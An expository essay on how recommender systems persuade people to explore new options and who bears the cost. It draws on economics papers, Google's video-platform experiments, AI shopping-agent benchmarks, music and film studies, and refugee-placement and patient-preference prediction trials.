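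A recommender can get someone to try the café without paying or forcing her. It picks one person at random and tells her to go. If the café turns out to be good, the recommender sends the other 99 there too. Otherwise, it sends them to the usual one. They all know this rule, but none of them can tell whether she was the one picked.

Suppose it tells the young woman to go to the new café. This can happen in two ways.

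| Why it sends her | Chance | Expected dinner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She is the tester | 0.01 | 5.2 |
| Someone else has found that the café is good | 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297 | 8 |

So she can expect (0.01 × 5.2 + 0.297 × 8) / 0.307, or about 7.9 points. That is more than 6, so she goes, despite a 3% chance that she is the tester. If the recommender sends her to the usual café instead, she knows that the new one is a 4, and she follows that advice too. Before the recommender picks a tester, each person can expect about 6.6 points instead of 6.

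In *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) show that this holds generally. If people think they are equally likely to be anywhere in the line, a recommender can do as well as if they had to follow its recommendations. Someone who could be anywhere in the line wants the average person to do well, which is also the recommender's goal.

The scheme fails if people know their places in the order. The first person would know that nobody had gone before her, so she would refuse. The second would know that the first had refused, which would make her the tester, so she would refuse too, and so would everyone after her.

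The recommender can more easily get people to explore if they are also unsure about the usual choice. Suppose the 100 people are new in town. The best-known restaurant is equally likely to be a 4 or an 8. The new café has a 15% chance of being a 12 and is otherwise a 4, so it still averages 5.2. The first person goes to the restaurant. If the recommender published her rating, the second person would try the café after a 4, but nobody would ever try it after an 8.

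If the recommender doesn't reveal the rating, it can send the second person to the café whenever the rating is 4 and three-sevenths of the time when it is 8. When she gets this advice, she can work out that the restaurant is worth 5.2 on average, so the café is just as good a bet. This raises the chance that she tries the café from 50% to 71%. A result in Slivkins's *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) implies that no recommender could raise it further. The third person is easier to persuade, because the second may have loved the café. In this example, the recommender can ensure that at least one of the first four people tries it.

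Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of people who choose the worse option stays below a fixed limit, however many people come after them. So the average loss per person shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. The recommender also does better when people know their place in line less precisely. Drivers, for instance, may know only whether they are travelling before, during or after rush hour. According to the paper, the president of the navigation app Waze admitted that the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route.

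### Dinners that vary and cafés that are new

One trial isn't enough if a good café sometimes serves a bad dinner. *Exploration and Persuasion* explains a method, from *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015), that hides a few trials among many ordinary recommendations:

1. The recommender sends the first people to the familiar option, to learn how good it is.
2. After that, with a small probability ε, it lets a bandit algorithm choose for the next person.
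3. The rest of the time, it recommends whatever looks best on the evidence from the trials so far.

People will follow its advice as long as

ε < ⅓ × E[max(G, 0)],

where G is how much better the unfamiliar option looks than the familiar one after the first step, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. In the newcomers' example, with 12 points counted as 1, the café looks 0.1 better half the time and worse otherwise. The average of max(G, 0) is then 0.05, so ε has to be below one in sixty. This rule is cautious, and a recommender could often run more trials than it allows. But if it keeps to the rule, the bandit algorithm learns from fewer than one person in sixty. Slivkins calls the resulting loss the "price of incentives", and it can be arbitrarily large. If nothing that people learn about the familiar option could ever make the unfamiliar one look better, no recommender of this kind can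 get anyone to try it.

Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, study recommendations for products that everyone knows few people can have tried, such as a café that has just opened. They use "spam" for recommending a product before there is evidence that it is worth recommending. People will follow spam only if they think it might be genuine, and at first the only genuine recommendations come from the recommender's own research.

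Suppose the recommender sends a critic to the café from the original example. If the café is good, the critic has a 20% chance of recognizing it, and she never praises a bad one. If she praises it, the recommender sends everyone. If she doesn't, it can send 13 of the 100 people under the paper's formula. If it sent more, anyone who got the advice would expect less than 6 points and ignore it. With a critic who recognized half of all good cafés, it could send 27, and with no critic it couldn't send anyone.

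The best policy therefore starts with very little spam and increases it over time, as people find it more plausible that earlier visitors liked the café. The spam stops if no good news arrives for long enough. Che and Hörner draw a similar conclusion about inflated online ratings. Some inflation gets people to try new things, but a site that allows too much loses its credibility.

All these results assume that people know the rule, trust the recommender to keep to it, and calculate correctly. Slivkins points out that real people may dislike being singled out for a trial or may not want to follow advice that comes without evidence. Researchers are still trying to relax these assumptions, as in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026).

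The recommender must also be run for its users' benefit. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) gives conditions under which a monopolist that personalizes recommendations for people with different tastes will make some that reduce welfare. A diner who gets a puzzling recommendation can't tell whether it will help other diners or only the seller.

### When tastes differ

The trial was worth 59.4 points to the other 99 because they all shared the tester's tastes. Suppose instead that someone else may dislike a café the tester liked. Before anyone tries the café, each person still has a 30% chance of liking it.

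| Chance that another person likes it if the tester did | What she expects after a good report | Total gain for the other 99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 8 | 59.4 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 35.6 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 11.9 |
| 50% or less | 6 or less | 0 |

A good report still raises the chance that people will like the café from 30% to 50%, but that isn't enough to make them change cafés, so the tester has lost 0.8 points without helping anyone.

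People with unusual tastes can do much worse than this. Suppose 90 of the 100 people share one taste and 10 share another, and knowing what one group thinks of a café doesn't help predict what the other will think. A new café opens every week for 100 weeks, and each person eats out once a week. The table shows how many points each person can expect to gain over the 100 weeks, compared with always going to the usual café.

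| What the recommender does | Each of the 90 | Each of the 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone tests one café, and it tells only the tester's own group the result | +52.6 | +4.6 |
| Everyone tests one café, and it sends everybody wherever the tester liked | +50.2 | −17.0 |
| Only the 90 test, and it tells only them the result | +58.4 | 0 |
| One person from each group tests every café, and it tells each group its own result | +58.4 | +46.0 |

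In the first row, everyone gives up the same 0.8 points, but each of the 10 gets about a tenth of the benefit, because only nine other testers share her taste. In the second row, the recommender doesn't account for differences in taste. It keeps sending the 10 to cafés that only the 90 are known to like, so the 10 would be better off ignoring it.

A recommender limited to one trial per café would choose the third row, because its total is higher than those of the first two. The 10 would then test no cafés and learn nothing. The last row is best for everyone, but each of the 10 has to test ten cafés, while each of the 90 tests about one. Even when a recommender serves a small group well, each member has to test more cafés because there are fewer people to share the trials.

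Differences in taste can also mean that the recommender doesn't need to send anyone. If a few of the 100 people love the new café's cuisine and expect it to be a 7, they will go on their own. Slivkins cites several studies, including one by Raghavan and colleagues, in which a recommender that reveals everything it knows works well because users differ enough from one another, but these studies rely on strong assumptions. The first visitors' opinions may also be a poor guide for people who don't love the cuisine as they do.

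### What Google measured

The best evidence on the value of exploration to a large group comes from Google. *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, by Su and colleagues, reports several experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users.

To compare users who got exploratory recommendations with users who didn't, Su and colleagues divided the videos as well as the users. Each group had, for example, 5% of the users and could see only its own 5% of the videos. If they had divided only the users, the system would soon have recommended good new videos discovered by the exploring group to the other group too, and the difference between them would have disappeared. The two shares were equal because 5% of users could hardly have made a difference to the platform's entire stock of videos.

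In one group, the system reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video received a certain number of positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for those places and had to compete like any other. The researchers counted how many videos went on to succeed without help.

| Positive reactions after the help ended | Period | Increase in the number of such videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
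| More than 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

The ordinary system had been missing many videos that people would have liked, including some that became huge hits. Hits increased by about the same amount at every level of success over three months, which suggests the extra videos weren't worse than the others.

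These figures don't show whether users were happier. To test that, Su and colleagues hid a random share of videos from each user for four weeks. The more they hid, the fewer people used the platform each day, and the fewer were predicted, based on surveys, to have had a satisfying experience. The loss grew over time. They infer that adding videos through exploration would have the opposite effect. This is plausible, but removing videos isn't the same as adding them, and they acknowledge the benefit might level off once there are enough videos.

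A six-week experiment tested exploration on users more directly. The system normally ranked videos partly by its best estimate of whether a user would finish them. In the experiment, it instead used a score drawn at random from the range of plausible estimates. For instance, if the estimated chance of a user finishing one video was 70% with no uncertainty, and the chance for another was 60% give or take 15 points, the second would come first about a quarter of the time. The number of satisfied daily users rose, and the number of topics on which users reacted positively to something rose by 1.25%. Much of the benefit may have come from this platform's users liking fresh videos, as the researchers suggest.

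In another experiment, the researchers trained one model on data from users who had received exploratory recommendations and another on data from users who hadn't, then used both models in a system that did no exploring. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploratory data, and its advantage grew over three months. These users got better recommendations because the system had tried things out on other people.

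The results are averages, so they don't show whether exploration mostly hurt some users and mostly helped others. The system was much more uncertain about new and unpopular videos, but about equally uncertain about heavy and light users, so this method has no obvious tendency to explore more with either group.

### Sharing out the trials

The Toulouse School of Economics interview with Hörner, *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), describes his work with Che as a search for systems that benefit people as a group, although some people bear more of the burden. A recommender could reduce that burden by paying the tester. The other 99 diners could cover her expected loss if each gave up less than a hundredth of a point. Kremer and colleagues find that a recommender with little money should spend it all on the first person it wants to persuade to explore, because everyone after her is easier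 to convince.

The recommender could also have people take turns. If the 100 people have the same tastes and each tests one of 100 cafés, each loses 0.8 points once and gains an expected 0.6 points 99 times. That seems fair as long as a bad dinner hurts them all about equally. If one of them can rarely afford to eat out, equal turns would burden her more. Sending the person who loses least would be kinder and reduce the total loss, although that person could reasonably object to always going first.

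People can also disagree about what an equal share is. Suppose two offices with the same tastes, one of 90 people and one of 10, want to know whether a café is good, and it takes ten dinners to be sure. If they split the dinners by headcount, the large office eats nine and the small one eats one. But each office would have needed ten dinners on its own, so cooperating saves them ten in total. A common rule in bargaining theory would split that saving equally, so each office would eat five. The small office will prefer the split by headcount, and the large office will prefer the bargaining rule.

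Either office might also wait for the other to go first. In much of the earlier research that Kremer and colleagues review, people who can learn from each other's experiments do too few of their own, because each hopes to benefit from someone else's.

A recommender may have to decide which users get more exploration and which get less. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *UOEP*, argue that exploring equally for everyone harms users in the long run. In their simulations on a short-video dataset, users who clicked on fewer recommendations tended to do better with more exploration. This can be consistent with the earlier finding that people with short histories tolerate less novelty, since someone can have a long history and still click rarely, perhaps because the system has never found what she likes. More exploration may help her, even if it is also a burden.

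### Consent to being the tester

Each of the 100 diners has a good reason to accept the recommender's rule, since it raises the points they can expect from 6 to about 6.6. But accepting the rule doesn't mean agreeing to be the tester. If the young woman knew the recommender had picked her, she would expect only 5.2 points and refuse.

Patients in a randomized medical trial often don't know which treatment they are getting either, but their doctors first tell them they are in a trial and ask for their agreement. A company could similarly tell people that a few of its recommendations are trials and let them opt out. This wouldn't undermine the scheme, because in the theory people already know the rule and follow the advice anyway. The company only has to hide who the tester is. If it also hides the rule, it can't cite these results in its defense.

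The usual reply to objections about consent is that not exploring also harms people. If nobody tries the new café, the 100 diners lose an expected 58.6 points between them, and a good café may close. The diners never find out what they missed, so they don't complain. A recommender that never experiments is also biased, because it keeps sending people to whatever became popular first.

This reply is convincing for dinners and short videos, where a bad trial does little harm and the people who bear it usually benefit from many others. It is much weaker when one person could suffer a large loss that nothing later makes up for. If a career adviser steered a graduate into an untested training course so that next year's graduates could learn from her experience, and the course turned out badly, a gain for the average graduate would not compensate her.

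Kremer and colleagues mention a medical case where disclosure stopped people from learning more. An Israeli court ordered the government to reveal how children had done after liver transplants in public hospitals. The figures were far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly chose to have the operation abroad, and transplants in Israel almost stopped. If the government had kept the figures secret, the hospitals might have gained enough experience to show how good they were. But parents making such a serious decision have a strong claim to see the evidence, even if it is weak and they may misread it.

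A personal assistant raises a further problem because it is supposed to work for one person. If each of the 100 diners had a perfectly loyal assistant, every assistant would recommend the usual café, and nobody would try the new one. The assistants could do better by agreeing to take turns recommending the new café and share the results. Each would then sometimes have to send its user to a café it expected to be slightly worse, but it could tell her so and ask whether she was willing to go.

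## Interfaces that help people test their own tastes

To say whether she is willing to try something, the young woman has to know enough about it to tell whether it might suit her. Saracay and colleagues studied this problem in shopping. Their model, CoPref, uses three kinds of product feature from economics. The kinds differ in what a shopper needs before she can form a preference. The examples here are about hiking boots.

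| Kind of feature | Example | What helps her form a preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Size, price, colour | A question |
| Experience | How bulky the boots look | Examples she can react to |
| Credence | Lug depth | An explanation |

Suppose a shopper asks for brown boots in her size for under £120, and 40 pairs fit that description. The assistant shows her a slim pair and a bulky pair, and she realizes she wants slim ones, which leaves 15. It then explains that deeper lugs grip better in mud. She plans to walk on wet hills, so she asks for deep lugs, which leaves four. If the assistant had only asked her what lug depth she wanted, she would have had to guess. She might also have passed over the best pair when the assistant recommended it, because she wouldn't have known what was good about it.

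In this model, an "experience" feature is one that a shopper can judge from examples on a screen. Looking at examples takes much less effort than wearing the boots, but she can't learn from them whether the boots rub.

### Choosing a sweater

Saracay and colleagues tested the model on 25 people, most of them probably under 30, who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, people could state a preference, ask for examples, ask for an explanation or say they didn't care. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

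These percentages may overstate how much people learned about their tastes. The researchers counted any written answer as a preference and had no comparison group that got the same question twice without help. Some people might have come up with an answer the second time anyway. Nobody wore a sweater, so the study also can't show whether people would have liked what they asked for.

People needed help with different features. Apart from whether the sweater was for men or women, no feature fell into the same category for everyone. An assistant therefore can't explain the same things to everyone, and has to notice what each person is unsure about.

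### Shoppers who already have a target

CoShop, the benchmark built on this model, tests whether AI agents give that kind of help. It has 100 simulated shoppers for each of its clothes, film and book catalogues. Each shopper has a target item that a real customer bought or rated highly. A clothes shopper starts out aware of about four of the roughly 37 features that matter to her. The agent can talk to her for up to five turns before it searches the catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if she picks the target.

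Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them in conversation. The best result in conversation on any catalogue was GPT-5.2's 56% on clothes, which is better than it sounds because there were more than 37,000 items to choose from. On books, GPT-5.2 succeeded only 6% of the time.

The agents mostly failed because they relied on questions. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57% of the time when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations. It typically asked nine questions, and a fifth of its questions were requests to confirm something shoppers had already made clear. None of the five models regularly explained technical features without being asked. GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, used all five turns and did better than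 GPT-5.2 on films and books.

When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of its examples with complete ones, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Both models that they tested with access to the shopper's past purchases or ratings scored lower than they did without it. Newer models might use a history better, but these two would have helped the shopper more by describing a few items fully.

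CoShop measures only how well an agent recovers a preference, because each target is fixed. An agent would score zero if it introduced a shopper to a film she would love even more than the target and she picked it. The shoppers also never change their minds. Some of the difficulty is also artificial, because the benchmark sorts features by a statistical rule applied to people's histories. Under this rule, all 100 book shoppers need an explanation before they can have a preference about the author, although many real readers could name a favourite author.

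### Showing people what the system doesn't know

An interface that supports open-ended discovery has to show people things that nobody has already picked out as right for them. Bart Knijnenburg and his colleagues proposed "recommender systems for self-actualization", which are meant to help people develop and understand their own tastes. *Beyond the top-N* (2018) describes algorithms that produce four lists alongside the usual list of best guesses. One idea in this work is to show people things the system is unsure whether they will like.

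Suppose a music app predicts that the young woman would rate a new single by her favourite band 8, give or take half a point, and a flamenco track 5, give or take 3. An ordinary list would put the single first, while a list of uncertain items would put the flamenco track first. She would learn more about her taste from playing the flamenco track than from playing the single and rating it 8 as expected. Her rating of the flamenco track would also do more to improve the app's predictions, whether she gave it a 2 or an 8. She also knows that the track is a trial, unlike the diner whom a recommender secretly picks to test a café.

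There is little evidence on how well these interfaces work. *Testing a Recommender System for Self-Actualization* presents a research plan rather than results, and *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024) lists self-actualization among the largely underexplored uses of recommenders. *Reading news with a purpose* reports that giving news readers different goals, "Broaden Horizons" or "Discover the Unexplored", influenced which recommended articles they intended to read. They may not have gone on to read those articles, since people often save articles they never open.

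### Six weeks with a new genre

Music researchers have tested a tool that lets people decide how far to go from their usual taste. Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, asked Spotify users to pick a genre they were curious about and explore it in four sessions over six weeks. The tool scored each track in the genre by

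w × P + (1 − w) × G,

where P is how well the track matches the listener's current taste, G is how typical it is of the genre, and w is a number from 0 to 1 that she sets with a slider. Here is how the slider might affect two jazz tracks, with P and G scored out of 10.

| Track | P | G | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet guitar trio | 9 | 3 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
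| Big-band standard | 4 | 9 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

For the first week, people got a playlist made at either 0.2 or 0.8, assigned at random. After that, they could move the slider. When the genre was far from their usual taste, people found the typical playlist more helpful and satisfying than the personalized one. So if the young woman wants to find out whether she likes jazz, an assistant probably shouldn't start with the jazz that sounds most like her indie rock.

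People who started with the typical playlist also set the slider slightly further from their own taste in the next session, but this effect faded in later sessions. People also became less interested over time. The share who played their playlist more than once fell from 86% for the first playlist to 55% for the third, and participants moved the slider less.

By the fourth session, the tracks people played most on Spotify had moved a little closer to the genre they had chosen. This could reflect a new taste, but the study had no group without the tool, and Liang and Willemsen say they can't tell whether the tool caused the change. The tool also saved its playlists to people's Spotify accounts, and the researchers asked them to listen, so some of the shift may have come from people doing as they had agreed. The shift was larger among those who started with the typical playlist. The researchers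 assigned the starting playlists at random, so the tool probably did affect what people played. The study ended with the fourth session, so we don't know whether anyone kept listening to their chosen genre afterwards.

Another way to introduce a genre is to recommend a wide range of music from it. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) found that people mostly unfamiliar with electronic music became more willing to explore it when their recommendations were highly diverse. Both these diverse recommendations and Liang and Willemsen's typical playlists gave listeners more of the genre than a selection matched to their existing taste would have.

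### A slider on a film site

*Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* has better evidence on whether exploration lasts, because the researchers followed people for three months after removing the new features. They had first interviewed 17 users of the film site MovieLens. Of the 16 who discussed whether they had felt stuck with recommendations that were too narrow, 12 said they had, though many didn't mind. Popular ideas for new features included a row of broader recommendations and a slider to adjust how broad they were.

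The researchers then ran a six-week experiment with 1,859 active users, whom they divided into those with narrow tastes and those with broad ones. One group saw no change to the site. A second group got a row of films chosen from all 24 clusters into which the researchers had sorted the catalogue. A third group got a row with a five-level slider. At the lowest level, the films came from only five similar clusters, and each higher level added about five more.

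People rarely used the slider. Over the six weeks, those with broad tastes used it 0.93 times on average and those with narrow tastes 0.67 times. The table shows the results for people with narrow tastes.

| Average for people with narrow tastes | No change, during | Slider, during | No change, after | Slider, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits a month | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Films looked at per visit | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
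| Variety of the films they rated | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The slider group visited more often during the experiment and in the three months after it. The researchers also treat the rise in films looked at as a lasting effect on exploration, but that difference appeared only after the slider was removed and was barely statistically significant. The researchers made dozens of comparisons, so this one could easily be due to chance. The films the slider group rated were no more varied than those rated by people who saw no change, either during or after the experiment, so there is little sign that the slider broadened anyone's tastes.

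People with broad tastes may have been worse off. During the experiment, those with the slider added 0.69 films per visit to their wishlists, compared with 1.03 for those who saw no change. In the following months, those who had only the row of broad recommendations also added fewer films than those who saw no change. People with broad tastes already watched a wide range of films, and the new features may have displaced better suggestions.

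The researchers conclude from a survey that people preferred the ready-made row to adjusting a slider. The average scores differed by about a tenth of a point or less on a five-point scale, so the survey is weak evidence that people disliked having control and stronger evidence that the slider didn't add much.

### People who won't do the work

These results support the common complaint that most people won't bother with such tools. Ordinary users would probably do even less than the people in these studies, since the MovieLens users had logged in at least 12 times and rated at least 20 films in a year, and Liang and Willemsen paid their participants.

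Not testing one's tastes can also be reasonable. Suppose setting up a trial of several new genres takes the young woman 5 points of effort and has a one in ten chance of leading her to a genre that adds a point to every evening of listening. The expected benefit would take 50 evenings to match her effort. If an assistant did most of the setup, reducing her effort to 1 point, it would take ten.

An assistant can therefore help by reducing the work while leaving her to judge the music. The row of broad films did this because people only had to look at it. People with narrow tastes who got only the row also visited more often in the following months than those who saw no change. *Let Me Introduce You* (2026) proposes adding introductions to songs on streaming services to encourage people to explore. A short introduction could help her learn what to listen for in a flamenco track, much as an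 explanation of lug depth helps her learn what to look for in a boot. She wouldn't have to adjust anything.

Conversation may also be easier than a slider. A listener might not know whether to set jazz to 0.4 or 0.6, but she can say that she liked the piano and not the trumpet. *User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that people who built their own music recommenders by talking to a language model clarified needs they hadn't put into words and came to understand their preferences better. But people can feel that they understand their tastes and be wrong. A better test would be to have them predict, before and after the conversation, how much they would like some unfamiliar songs, and then play them the songs.

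Building a recommender through conversation still takes effort, and the people who would gain most from exploring may be the least likely to make that effort. On MovieLens, people with narrow tastes used the slider less than people with broad tastes, even though they showed most of the signs of benefit. An assistant that waits for users to ask for something different will mostly help people who already look for it. It could instead occasionally suggest something different, tell the user it is a trial, and ask one question afterwards.

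## When an assistant should shortcut the search

An assistant that can both make predictions and suggest trials has to decide which to offer. In the café example, the young woman's usual café is worth 6 points a visit, and the new one has a 30% chance of being worth 8 and a 70% chance of being worth 4. Suppose an assistant predicts whether she will like the new café, and is right 80% of the time both when she would like it and when she wouldn't. The table shows the average results if 100 newcomers to different towns each faced this choice.

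| Prediction | Café is an 8 | Café is a 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You will like it" | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| "You will not" | 6 | 56 | 62 |

After the prediction "you will like it", the chance that the café is good rises from 30% to 24/38, or 63%. A visit is worth about 6.5 points on average, so trying the café is worthwhile even for a single visit. After "you will not", the chance falls to 6/62, or about 10%. A trial then loses 1.6 points on average and adds only 0.19 points to each later visit, so it is worthwhile only if she has at least nine later visits, compared with two without a prediction.

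If all 100 people follow the advice, 14 of them have a bad dinner and can tell the assistant that evening. The 6 who would have loved their new café never go, so nobody learns that the assistant was wrong. An assistant that learns from its users' ratings will see only the mistakes where it was too optimistic, which could make it reject even more options.

The mistakes that nobody notices also lose more points. Over 51 visits, the 14 people lose 2 points each, or 28 in all, while the 6 lose 102 each, or 612 in all. To find one of those good cafés, the assistant would have to send about ten people to cafés it had rejected.

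Someone with nine or more later visits should try the café whatever the assistant predicts, so the prediction adds nothing for her.

| Later visits | Expected gain without a prediction | Expected gain with one | What the prediction adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 29.20 | 29.20 | 0 |

If she would make fifty later visits, the assistant would have to be right about 96% of the time before she should skip a trial on its advice.

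### Seven things to ask

The number of later visits is only one consideration. The table lists it with six others that have come up in earlier examples.

| Question | Favours a prediction | Favours trying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often will she use what she learns? | Once or twice | For years |
| How bad could a trial be? | It could injure or bankrupt her | It could waste an evening |
| Can she go back afterwards? | No | Yes |
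| How accurate is the prediction for her? | The assistant knows how she reacted to similar things | It knows only her age and job |
| Does the taste grow with exposure? | A first try would mislead her, and people who persisted can say how it went | The prediction assumes her tastes will stay as they are |
| Does she value the search? | It is a chore | She enjoys it or wants the skill |
| What did she ask for? | "Book me somewhere for tonight" | "Help me get to know the food here" |

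A prediction is more useful when a bad outcome would be worse. For the woman who can afford one dinner out a month, a bad dinner is worth 1 instead of 4. If the assistant predicts that she will like the new café, it still averages only 5.4 for her, so trying it is justified only if she can go back at least once. If the assistant predicts that she won't like it, she would need 23 later visits, which would take almost two years.

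The assistant needs to be accurate for the person asking, not just on average. An assistant that is right 80% of the time overall could be right 83% of the time for nine users in ten and only 50% of the time for the tenth, who has unusual tastes. When it rejects a café for her, there is still a 30% chance that the café is good, and she should try it if she has at least two later visits. If she trusts the overall figure, she will try it only if she has at least nine. She can discover the problem by trying the cafés it recommends, because only 30% of them will turn out well, instead of the 63% that the overall figure implies.

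For small choices, an assistant should usually do what the user asks. If she wants dinner in twenty minutes, it shouldn't use the meal to test her tastes. But she may not realize what she misses by asking for a quick answer every time. The assistant could occasionally tell her, for example, that it has rejected every Ethiopian restaurant in the city with little evidence that she would dislike them, and let her decide whether she minds.

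### Choices she can't undo

When a choice can't be undone, that can be a reason to learn more before making it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about developing wild land. A government that waits to build on a valley can still build later, but if it builds now, it can't restore the valley after learning how much people valued it. Waiting therefore has what economists call option value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk, and a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves this value out.

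The same reasoning applies to a tattoo. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the young woman will go on liking a design, making it worth 10 points to her, and a 40% chance that she will tire of it, making it worth −12. Getting it today is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 points on average, which is better than not getting it at all. If she pins the drawing to her wall for a year first, she will find out whether she tires of it, and can skip the tattoo if she does. Even if the delay takes a point off the value of a good tattoo, waiting is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 points on average.

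This works because she learns something during the year. She can fairly test whether she will tire of a tattoo by looking at a drawing of it, but nothing she does while waiting can show her what it is like to have lost her sense of smell. If she can learn about an outcome only by choosing it, waiting is of little use unless she spends the time learning from people who have already chosen it. Their reports are most useful here because she can't try the outcome first. Reports about a café are less useful because the most they can spare her is a bad dinner.

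When a user faces an irreversible choice, an assistant should check whether she can try a smaller version first and whether the option will still be there later. If she can learn safely by waiting, the assistant should help her wait, and otherwise it should find the best evidence from other people.

### Reactions nobody should discover by trial

Prediction is easiest to justify for harmful drug reactions, because patients gain nothing from discovering them firsthand. Before prescribing the HIV drug abacavir, doctors test patients for a gene variant called HLA-B*57:01, because carriers have a high risk of a dangerous allergic reaction.

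The test can be a good shortcut even if it is often wrong about carriers. If only half of them would react to the drug, the other half miss a drug that would have suited them and never find out, like the people who missed a good café. But they lose little because they can take a different drug, while trying this one could kill a carrier who does react. The patient also wants to get well, not to explore. Nearly every row of the table favors the shortcut here, and the case is easy partly because the test predicts what a drug will do to the patient's body rather than what he will like.

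### Where to send refugees

Switzerland's migration authority assigns refugees to one of 26 cantons, or regions. With narrow exceptions, such as close family ties, it doesn't ask them where they want to live, and legal restrictions make it hard to move afterwards. Refugees can't try several cantons and pick one, so using a prediction to place them replaces an official's decision rather than their own search.

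*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) tested an algorithm that uses a few facts, such as age, nationality, native language and family size, to predict how much each refugee would work in each canton. It recommends placements that maximize total predicted employment within each canton's quota. Between 2020 and 2023, the placement authority randomly selected about half of 2,000 cases (families or single people) to get the algorithm's recommendation. The rest got a recommendation for a canton drawn at random under the same quotas. Placement officers didn't know which method had produced a recommendation, and followed about 97% of them.

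Over three years, adults in the comparison group worked in 22.3% of months. The algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points, or less than one extra month of work per adult, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 4.3 points. The gap grew with time. After three years, at least one adult had a job in 47.7% of comparison cases, and the algorithm raised this share by 5.2 points. Both groups filled the same quotas, so the improvement can't have come from sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

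The same team had predicted a larger effect from an analysis of past placements, which suggested that the algorithm would raise employment from 15% to 26%. The closest comparison in the trial showed a gain of about 4.6 points instead of 11. Bansak and colleagues point out that the trial imposed nationality quotas and gave the algorithm less information.

Another possible reason is the winner's curse. Suppose five cafés are all worth 6, and an assistant's estimates are off by up to a point either way. Its top choice may then look like a 7, and anyone who judges the assistant by its own estimates will think it has found a better café. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated refugee placements in which no method could beat random assignment. The evaluation method from the original refugee study still showed gains of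 around 60%. But *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026) re-estimated the gains for the United States with methods less prone to this problem, and got results similar to the original ones. The trial is better evidence than any of these analyses because it counted jobs that people held.

The random placements also helped test the algorithm's rejections, by showing how refugees fared in cantons it would not have chosen for them. If the authority used the algorithm for everyone, it would lose most of that evidence, which would matter if conditions changed. They did change during the trial, when the pandemic closed restaurants and hotels. The algorithm, trained on earlier data, had no detectable effect for people placed in 2020 and 2021, but added 3.9 points for those placed in 2022 and 2023. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker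 evidence than the overall result.

Total employment can also rise while some groups do worse. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* (2024) argues that this kind of matching could lead to less employment for some groups of refugees than the policy it replaced, and proposes a way to adjust the predictions to make that less likely.

The algorithm is inexpensive and close to a clear improvement over a random draw. But the trial didn't compare it with letting refugees choose, and it measured employment, not whether they liked where they lived. A refugee might reasonably prefer a canton where she has a cousin to one where she would find a job two months sooner. An official could find this out by adding one question to a form. Some of the trial's researchers have already published a method that combines predicted employment with refugees' preferences.

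### Patients who can't say what they want

A patient in a coma can't say whether he wants a treatment, and most people leave no written instructions. In many countries, a relative then has to decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which relatives guessed wrong in roughly a third of cases.

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting the patient's choice from a large survey of people like him. The survey would record people's age, religion, education and health, along with the treatments they would want in various situations, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents a first working version, based on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people. This version predicted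 what participants would want after a cardiac arrest at least as well as their relatives did, according to the Technical University of Munich's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* Its best accuracy was 70.6%.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a doctor would be right by always guessing the most common answer. The participants were also answering a survey, and might have chosen differently when seriously ill.

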